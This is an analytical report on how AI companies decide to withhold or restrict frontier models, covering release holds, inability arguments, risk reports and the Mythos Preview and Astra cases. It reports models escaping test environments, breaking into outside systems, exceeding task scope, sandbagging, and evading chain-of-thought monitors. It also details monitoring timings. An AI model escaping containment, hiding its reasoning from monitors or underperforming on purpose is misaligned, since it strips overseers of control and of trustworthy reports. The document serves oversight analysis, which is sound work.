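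Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The policy gave it advance notice of a release but no veto, so its main power was electing directors. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has since replaced this version of the policy but still requires internal approval to release a model whose risks it considers high.

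Under the companies' written policies, Anthropic's officer was harder to bypass than OpenAI's advisory group. But OpenAI's group includes people from several parts of the company, while Anthropic's officer was one employee who worked beside the chief executive. The officer's approval right could help only if the officer was willing to use it against a colleague.

Google DeepMind relied on councils instead. Its February 2025 framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" found the safety case adequate. For models that reached an alert threshold, it listed three examples of bodies that might approve the response: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. An outsider could not tell from this which council would decide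 a particular case, or what would happen if two disagreed.

### What a hold can look like

A company can restrict a model without refusing outright to release it. The five main forms of hold differ in what the company withholds and what would end the restriction.

| Form | What the company withholds | What can end it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | The whole model, from everyone outside | A date, or the last outstanding check | GPT-5.6, for some weeks after US officials raised concerns |
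| Limited release | The model, from everyone not on a selected list | Good results from the first users, or stronger safeguards | Gemini 4 Argon, at first only for vetted cybersecurity experts |
| Weakened version | The most dangerous features | Better safeguards for those features | Astra, without its most advanced cyber features for most users |
| Pause on internal work | Training, or use by the company's own staff | A repair, followed by new tests | OpenAI's model for long tasks |
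| Cancellation | That model, for good | Nothing, although a successor can go through its own review | GPT-6.1 Astra |

A cancelled release can be hard to distinguish from a delayed one. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Beaumont had described the same decision as a delay. A company can retrain a rejected model and release the result under a new number, so outsiders may not learn how much of the old model the new one retains.

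A pause can cover training as well as use. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. After the agent reached the outside chatbot in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers of its network.

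### Waiting for a date or for evidence

A company can hold a model back until a fixed date or until evidence arrives. The choice matters most when nobody learns anything new in the meantime, because the company then releases the model if it set a date but keeps holding it back if it required evidence.

Setting a release date makes sense when waiting itself reduces the danger. If a model has found flaws in widely used software, a three-month delay gives the software's makers time to repair them. The same delay would not make a model that ignores its instructions any safer, unless staff used the time to retrain and retest it. In its staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI set a rough date that it could change in response to new evidence.

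OpenAI tested new safeguards before ending its 2026 pause on the model for long tasks. Staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. These included a monitor that followed whole sequences of actions and could interrupt them. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

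Some of the missed cases still look worrying. In one, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop in its environment, but the command timed out. OpenAI designed the tests, rated the severity and decided that the results were good enough. Waiting for evidence is stricter than waiting for a date only if the company sets a demanding standard, preferably in writing before it sees the results, and keeps to it.

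### Where the procedure can fail

Testing can start too late. OpenAI's 2025 framework required tests before release, but it required earlier reviews only if OpenAI forecast that the model might be dangerous during development. In July 2026 an unreleased research model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

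OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about the same size as the model that escaped. The monitors are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and they add roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost. Staff still had to estimate a model's ability before they knew whether to monitor it. By November OpenAI was monitoring all research use of its frontier models, which leaves less room for the same mistake.

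Tests can also be too short. OpenAI's standard tests missed the long-task model's failures because they were designed for models that worked for shorter periods. In one internal exercise, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its restricted environment, found one, and used it to post its work publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. A half-hour test would have missed this. OpenAI points to limited, monitored internal use as the remedy, since it can reveal problems that no fixed set of tests anticipates. That is sensible, but it means the company discovers some failures only after they happen. In the GitHub case, other people had already seen and copied the model's work by the time OpenAI closed the submission.

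OpenAI's framework puts the advisory group in a weak position. Leadership can reject the group's advice, proceed without it, or decline to reappoint its members. There is a case for this arrangement, since a chief executive who has to answer for a decision needs the power to make it, and an advisory group with a veto could stall a release indefinitely. To guard against misuse, OpenAI gives the Board the power to reverse leadership's decision. But under the framework, the committee gets its reports from leadership, whose decision it is checking. The arrangement would be stronger if the group sent its advice directly to the committee whenever leadership rejected it.

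The public may never learn of such a disagreement. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning for a major release doesn't cover the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or whether leadership followed it. A minority view within the group could be left out of the recommendation itself, because the chair can settle the group's position. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can request a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations under a separate policy on raising concerns.

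These protections depend on an employee knowing that something is wrong and being willing to say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also begun to admit outside assessors, signing agreements with four organisations in November 2026. A simpler step would be to state in each system card whether leadership followed the group's recommendation. That would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker, and the chief executive would have to defend in public any decision to overrule the group.

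## How can a company show that a model is not powerful enough to pose a risk?

The simplest reason for releasing a model is that it can't do the harmful thing, even if someone tries hard to make it. Researchers call this an inability argument, and for years it was the main one companies used. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to deploy because even the most advanced ones, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. It expected that to change soon.

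This argument is made most fully in research on safety cases, which engineers in nuclear power and aviation were writing long before AI companies did. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the practice to AI and distinguishes four kinds of argument. A company can argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm (inability), that measures around the model prevent harm (control), that the model could do harm but reliably doesn't (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified that it won't (deference). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will mostly use inability, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives companies a ready-made inability argument for cyberattacks.

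Clymer and colleagues define inability strictly. The model must be too weak to be dangerous even if the company published its weights and removed every restriction. A model that refuses to answer doesn't qualify, because someone could retrain it to comply. Researchers do not always distinguish refusal from inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, groups training a model to refuse with the claim that a model cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it. But refusal training is a safeguard, and it doesn't show what the model could do without that training.

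### The argument, step by step

Suppose a company wants to show that its new model can't give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The argument takes six steps, and the conclusion is no more certain than the weakest one.

**The company names the harm.** It describes who would do what, and how the model would help. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can identify a plausible path from the model to severe harm and can build tests that measure that danger closely. This step assumes that the company has thought of the right paths. Clymer and colleagues say that the company's red team, the people who play the attacker, must therefore be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the model's users and the model itself. That is hard for a small team when a model has hundreds of millions of users.

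**A company can list the abilities the harm requires.** Making a weapon takes a series of tasks, and the company looks for ones that a novice could not complete without help. If there is even one such task that the model can't help with, it can't enable the novice to make the weapon. This reasoning fails if the novice can get around that task, for example by paying someone else to do it or using other software.

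**Testers choose tasks that stand in for those abilities.** They can't ask people to make a real weapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as finding the mistake in a harmless laboratory procedure. A proxy must be no harder than the real task, because otherwise a model could fail the test and still be able to do the harm. Some proxies are only loosely related to the danger. For example, OpenAI's framework covers both biological and chemical weapons, but it gives priority to biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that is unusually good at chemistry could therefore look safer than it is.

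Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They give it tools, try different prompts, let it make repeated attempts and train it further on the task. Clymer and colleagues require that the model still fail after such training, which might use demonstrations by people who can do the task. They also require evidence that the training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.

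Testers can miss simple elicitation techniques. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had not used best-of-N, in which testers take several answers and keep the best, or chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason before it answers. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted more time for elicitation. It lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing this work.

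A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI aims to find an elicitation method that overcomes this, or else to assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's true abilities.

To compare a test result with the threshold, someone has to decide what score amounts to "meaningful" help, because the threshold is usually a sentence and the result is usually a number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* asks a company to defend both the internal and the external validity of its tests. Internal validity means that the test measured what the testers meant to measure. A test would lack it if, for example, a model failed a laboratory question because the file with the diagram did not load. External validity means that the result would also hold outside the test. It might not hold if the model fails alone but does well with a patient user who corrects its mistakes.

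**The assessment needs a margin for later improvement.** A company tests a model once, but people use it for months, finding better prompts and connecting it to better tools. Clymer and colleagues therefore require that the model remain too weak to pose a risk throughout the deployment window, the period for which the safety case is supposed to hold. This period is indefinite if the company publishes the model's weights.

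Anthropic's first policy required a model to be far enough below a threshold that it would not cross it even if trained with six times the effective computing power. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It had used observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the danger minimal while abilities were improving smoothly, but a safety margin should not depend on smooth improvement.

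### What a run of failures proves

Even if every other step is sound, a company needs a surprisingly large number of failed attempts to show that a model can't do something. Suppose testers give a model 60 independent attempts to write a working exploit, and it fails every time. Its true success rate may be zero. But it may also be low, and the testers may have been unlucky. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

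(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

After 60 failed attempts and no successes, the success rate could still be about 4.9 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even after 600 failures, the rate could still be about 0.5 per cent, which would give the same attacker about a 39 per cent chance.

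| Failed attempts in testing | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% | Practically certain |
| 600 | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |

The last two columns depend only on the ratio of the attacker's attempts to the testers'. To keep the attacker's chance of success at 1 per cent, the testers need about 300 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker will make.

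These figures are upper bounds. A model that has failed 600 times may well be unable to do the task at all, but the failures alone can't establish that. A company could be more confident if it knew why the model fails. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) mentions an inability argument based on understanding the system, but only as a theoretical possibility.

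Real tests provide weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, mainly because the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 60 attempts were ten tries at each of six tasks, and the model always gets the same result on the same task. The testers then have only six independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 4.9 per cent to 39 per cent. A fault shared by all the attempts has the same effect. If the testers forgot to give the model a tool it needs, another thousand such attempts would add almost no evidence.

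The test tasks may also differ from the ones real attackers would attempt. Testers choose a sample of tasks in advance, but attackers look for the target on which the model does best and learn from each failure.

An attacker who makes many attempts still has to recognise a success, so repeated attempts are most worrying where results are easy to check. An exploit is easy to check because the attacker can run it. With a biological procedure, a novice who receives 99 wrong answers and one right one may not be able to tell which is right, and testing each would take time and materials.

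### Below the line, above it, or impossible to say

An inability argument uses tests to show that a model lacks an ability that a harm requires, and therefore can't do the harm. If the model turns out to have the ability, the company loses one reason for thinking it safe, but that doesn't prove the model can do the harm. For example, a model that can correct a laboratory procedure may still be unable to guide a novice through making a weapon, which takes many other things.

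To show that a model is above the threshold, a company needs a different kind of evidence, such as a trial in which novices do much better with the model than without it, or a working exploit against a real, well-defended system. Such evidence is expensive, and for the worst harms nobody can collect it safely. A company can therefore have a model that scores too high for its tests to rule out danger, but no direct proof that the model is dangerous. It can then honestly say only that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

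When the evidence is inconclusive, the company has to rely on its policy to decide how to treat the model. If it chooses caution, biologists with harmless questions will run into filters that the model may not have needed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI chose caution on biological weapons in 2025, and OpenAI did so again for Astra's cyber abilities in 2026.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days earlier, organised protections into AI Safety Levels, and Opus 4 was the first model to get the third level. Anthropic said that, unlike with every previous model, it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. It had not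 concluded that the model had crossed this threshold.

Part of the evidence was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders scored the plans against a detailed list of requirements. People with only ordinary internet access scored 25 per cent on average, those who could also use Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The testers had removed both models' safeguards. Anthropic released Sonnet 4, the smaller model, on the same day as Opus 4, under its ordinary protections.

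The trial measured uplift directly, which makes it better evidence than a quiz, but it only tested planning on paper. A person with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. The margins of error were also more than ten percentage points either way. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Opus 4 gave no significant help, but it doesn't establish that a novice could have succeeded with the model's help. Anthropic's description of its own position fits this evidence well.

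The protections had the four layers Anthropic had outlined the previous October: control over who gets access, filters that check questions and answers as they appear, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response when someone finds a way past the other layers.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other tools to carry out tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, a threshold for systems that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but switched on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. From then on, its case for releasing such a system depended on its safeguards, whereas three months before the release it had written that its models were safe because of their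 limitations.

Neither company had to stop a release, because the safeguards were ready. That makes the decisions less impressive as examples of restraint, though they were still sensible. A company that prepares safeguards in advance can admit that it does not know whether a model is powerful enough to pose a risk, and still release it.

### When a model passes every test

A test becomes saturated when models do so well on it that it can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. This has happened to many of the tests of whether a model could do an AI researcher's job, though they still work for weaker models. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which Anthropic concedes that the model had saturated most of its automated evaluations, so they no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out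 the next level of autonomy.

Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to publish such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

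Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of its system card, the model beat the best human results on every task in Anthropic's automated research suite. On one task, which involves rewriting code to make it run faster, it achieved a 399-fold improvement, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. The test could still measure improvement between models, but it could no longer help show that a model was too weak to pose a risk, because Mythos Preview had already outperformed the best people.

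Anthropic then needed other reasons for its verdict. It acknowledged that the new model's abilities were above the previous trend but attributed the gain to advances by its human researchers. It also judged that the model could not yet replace its research staff, especially the senior ones. It was less confident in this verdict than in its verdict on any earlier model.

Companies can write harder tests, but this gets more difficult as models improve. A test of research ability needs problems that take experts days or weeks and have answers that somebody can mark. Anthropic partly fell back on surveying its employees about how they used the models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends giving these surveys a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR also points out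 that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely, so a survey about whether a model could replace a researcher might miss the danger.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with that rating because of evidence that appeared later, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic's conclusion was reasonable, but the report did not adequately support it. Such a report is a poor basis for a release decision, because the company has to decide before the later evidence is available.

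### The August 2026 risk report and Model 2

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. *Risk Report* (2026) assesses three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

The report also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, which Anthropic described as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest released model at the time. Staff were using both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing training data. Model 2 was a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but Anthropic did not see a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Another unreleased model, Model 1, was broadly similar to the Mythos models, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely.

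Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, although it was stronger than anything the company sold. Anthropic told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*), so it did not present the decision as a safety measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz guesses that the model may have been too specialised for general use, or that Anthropic may have worried that releasing it could cause harm or help competitors.

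Anthropic did not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2 because it didn't plan to release the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Model 2 had a much shorter review before staff began to use it, mostly discussions among the people responsible, and Anthropic first used it in a few places with better controls. Most of the evidence came from earlier checkpoints. As a result, Anthropic knew less about its most capable model than about the weaker ones it had released.

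Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two parts, and the company concluded that its models met neither. The company said it was less sure of this than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in its models' abilities. It relied on four other kinds of evidence.

The closest thing to a conventional test was CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, to leave room for the test to show progress. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 50.3 per cent and Model 2 62.8 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

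Model 2 was well short of that mark, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. But Mythos Preview oddly did better than the newer Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved most reliably. The test also covers only part of research. It measures whether a model can find the cause of a problem that someone has already solved, but not whether it can decide which problems are worth working on.

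Anthropic also used the judgement of its staff, who did not think the models could replace the whole research team. To measure the pace of progress, it used its own version of a public index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on this index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of ordinary progress, though he suspects that the index underrates the model. One measure therefore showed a large gain and the other a small one, and Anthropic had no established test left to decide between them.

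The fourth kind of evidence came from the company's own work. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Nobody can measure this speed-up directly, because nobody can observe how fast the same research would have gone without AI.

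Anthropic looked at other sciences too, partly by interviewing people who work in them. One interviewee estimated the acceleration in robotics at about 10 per cent. In biotechnology, physical bottlenecks such as the time experiments take still limited the acceleration.

The company described the doubling threshold as an early warning. It worries most about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, until a single year brings progress equivalent to between a thousand and ten billion times as much computing power. A doubling is small enough by comparison to leave some time to react, so a mistake about the exact date of crossing is less serious than it sounds, provided someone still notices the crossing early.

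Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Much of its reasoning relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act against the company without its monitoring detecting it. Its argument about how the models behave therefore depends on a claim about what they are unable to do. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues call this scheming inability, where scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They distinguish it from harm inability, the claim that a model could not cause the harm even if it schemed.

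Anthropic's evidence for this claim was that the models do badly at tasks such as reasoning without writing their thoughts down. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but is not impressed by the evidence, because a model with strong covert abilities might hide them in the tests. Anthropic acknowledged that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It listed two possibilities among the limits of its assessment: that the models are better at concealment than it believes, and that abilities change suddenly as models grow, which would leave little of any safety margin.

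**Chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic rated these risks as low, with substantial uncertainty about new kinds of weapon. With Opus 4, it had stopped arguing that its models were too weak to help with known biological weapons, so its case depended on safeguards, and gaps in them mattered far more than they would have for weaker models. Anthropic disclosed in the report that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on about 133 million conversations between contractors and its models.

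In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other confidential data. Its central estimate, set out in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether Anthropic was above or below a doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also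 very uncertain how to combine it.

Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing to investors. An earlier version of the filing, which Zinner quotes, had said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" it. Because the declaration rested on a forecast, Anthropic was not withdrawing what it had said about the July models, but the August reassurance about automated research had lasted less than three months.

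### Why companies like the argument, and why it runs out

The great merit of inability is that it doesn't depend on what a model is disposed to do. For a model that might scheme, the risk is roughly a product:

P(harm through scheming) = P(the model schemes) × P(harm, if it schemes)

The risk that a model causes harm on its own depends on how likely it is to try and how likely it is to succeed if it tries. Nobody knows how to measure the first factor well, but it hardly matters if a convincing inability argument shows that the chance of success is very small. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues use capability tests to estimate that chance. The same reasoning applies to malicious users. If a model can't help build a weapon, the company need not worry about who is asking, whether the filters are running, or whether a thief has copied the weights.

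Outsiders can check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability more easily than most other safety claims a company makes. They can refute it with one clear demonstration of the capability, without knowing how the company's monitoring works. A claim that safeguards are strong enough is harder to test from outside because it covers staff, software and procedures that outsiders rarely see.

The argument still depends partly on the model's dispositions, because it assumes that the model tried its best in the tests, and a model that recognises a test might not. Training the model on the task reduces this problem, but only if the training works on a model that is holding back.

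A worse problem is that a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to use weak elicitation, because the results look much like those of a weak model. The company can address this by reporting how hard the testers tried as well as how badly the model did. The report should include how many attempts they made, which tools they used, how much extra training they gave the model, and whether the same methods had brought out abilities that they already knew another model to have. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the testers didn't try hard enough to find it.

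But the main objection to this argument is that it holds only for a time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* accepts that if abilities keep growing, models will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds, and companies will then have to argue that nobody will use those abilities to cause unacceptable harm. OpenAI and Anthropic reached that point on biological weapons in 2025. The argument can also stop holding for a model that hasn't changed, if users find a better way to prompt it or connect it to a new tool. A company that judges a model not powerful enough to pose a risk should therefore date that judgment and list the changes that would require new tests.

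Companies can still argue that a model is not powerful enough to pose a risk if the model is small or the threshold is higher. When Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter protections, it also said that it had ruled out the need for the next level of protections. A company might accept that its model helps novices with known weapons but still show that the model can't help experts invent new ones. To show this, it would need tests that the model fails, which are the scarcest kind.

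## What happened when models were judged too capable for release?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted a new model that was unusually good at computer security. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI delayed Astra in August, and Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected users at the end of September. OpenAI applied a threshold it had written in advance, while Anthropic acted without one. All three companies later released a powerful model to ordinary customers, with safeguards against its most dangerous uses.

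### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In the weeks before the announcement, its staff used the model to search for zero-days. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that they found thousands, across every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

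A count of flaws doesn't show how serious they are or how many an attacker could exploit. But *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" of exploiting flaws as well as finding them. Based on that description, the model might well have met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack, which requires working exploits against many well-defended systems.

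Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but it did publish a 244-page system card, its first for a model that it was not releasing commercially. In the card's abstract, Anthropic attributes its decision not to sell the model generally to the model's "large increase in capabilities."

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to hold back Mythos Preview. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack, and its other thresholds would not have blocked a commercial release either. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons require filters and user vetting, and the threshold for misaligned models requires a public report.

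The decision to withhold Mythos Preview was therefore separate from Anthropic's policy, which would have allowed a general release and had no test for ending the hold. The decision reflects well on Anthropic's caution but less well on the policy, which did not cover a danger that the company thought serious enough to withhold its best model. The lack of a rule also makes the hold easier to dismiss as marketing.

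Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws before attackers can use them. DataNorth names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants. They could use the model only for defensive work.

Participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the participants, enough to buy 800 billion output tokens at that price, so they could search a great deal of code before paying anything. Anthropic gave another $4 million to organisations that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

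In April Anthropic announced no plan for a commercial release. In June it released a new model in two configurations. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the configuration for general use, with additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Claude Mythos 5 but made it available only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing.

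The hold on Mythos Preview thus ended with the release of a safer successor, and Mythos Preview itself did not go on general sale. In April Anthropic had withheld a whole model, but from June it blocked only certain uses of a model that the public could buy. Far more people could then use the model for ordinary work, but public safety came to depend on the safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a user who got past the safeguards could reach abilities that Anthropic meant only for its partners.

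Anthropic has kept this division, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as another pair in November. It still warned in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available "comes with risks".

### Astra moves from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had a written threshold for cyberattack capability, which Anthropic's policy left out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level.

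Without waiting for proof, OpenAI tightened its protection of the model's weights, moved testing into isolated environments and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

From the same day, OpenAI monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, including outside training and testing. OpenAI described the system on 18 August. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.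 OpenAI also allowed up to 30 minutes for the alert, so a model could continue for about an hour before anyone stopped it.

#### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering more evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. This was weak evidence that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, because that threshold concerns flaws nobody knows about yet. Astra might also have seen some of the answers in its training data.

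OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine on which Google had tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Astra ran code of its choice on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in an attack. OpenAI was still reporting these to V8's maintainers when it published the results.

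Specialists also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A browser normally runs a web page's code in a sandbox, which keeps the code away from the rest of the computer. Astra found previously unknown flaws and linked them into an attack that started when the browser opened a page, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

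On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which none of its earlier models had done. These results were much better evidence than a benchmark score because they involved real software and working attacks.

OpenAI described Astra's abilities in looser terms than the threshold uses. The threshold requires a model to find and exploit flaws "without human intervention", but OpenAI's announcement of the rating said Astra could do so "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. A model that needed a specialist to correct it once or twice would meet the second description but not the first. Astra also scored only 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, another test of exploit-writing, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

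OpenAI was still right to use the higher rating. Rating Astra too low might have led it to release a dangerous model with inadequate protection, which would have been worse than some delay and inconvenience from rating it too high.

#### What OpenAI required before release

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm from malicious users and from the model acting without permission.

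OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyberattack requests written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would give

1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51

or about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. But it explains why OpenAI put other layers behind the model's refusals, including filters on the whole system and later checks for misuse. For accounts that it considers higher-risk, OpenAI also makes the model refuse a broader range of requests.

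OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a stricter test, in which attackers adapt to the model's answers over a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI had used different attackers in training, so Astra had not improved merely by learning these particular attacks.

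OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions by Astra. The model had to pass tests of whether it stayed within its limits before employees could use it, and OpenAI then restricted its use for an initial period. OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use whenever Astra had access to tools, and this monitoring can automatically stop suspicious activity.

OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitoring at release. Much of the monitoring depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

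These conditions were artificial, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra stayed within its restrictions more often than Sol did. Even so, OpenAI was releasing its most capable model for hacking while one of its main methods of supervision was becoming less reliable. OpenAI therefore had reason to keep the most advanced cyber features restricted.

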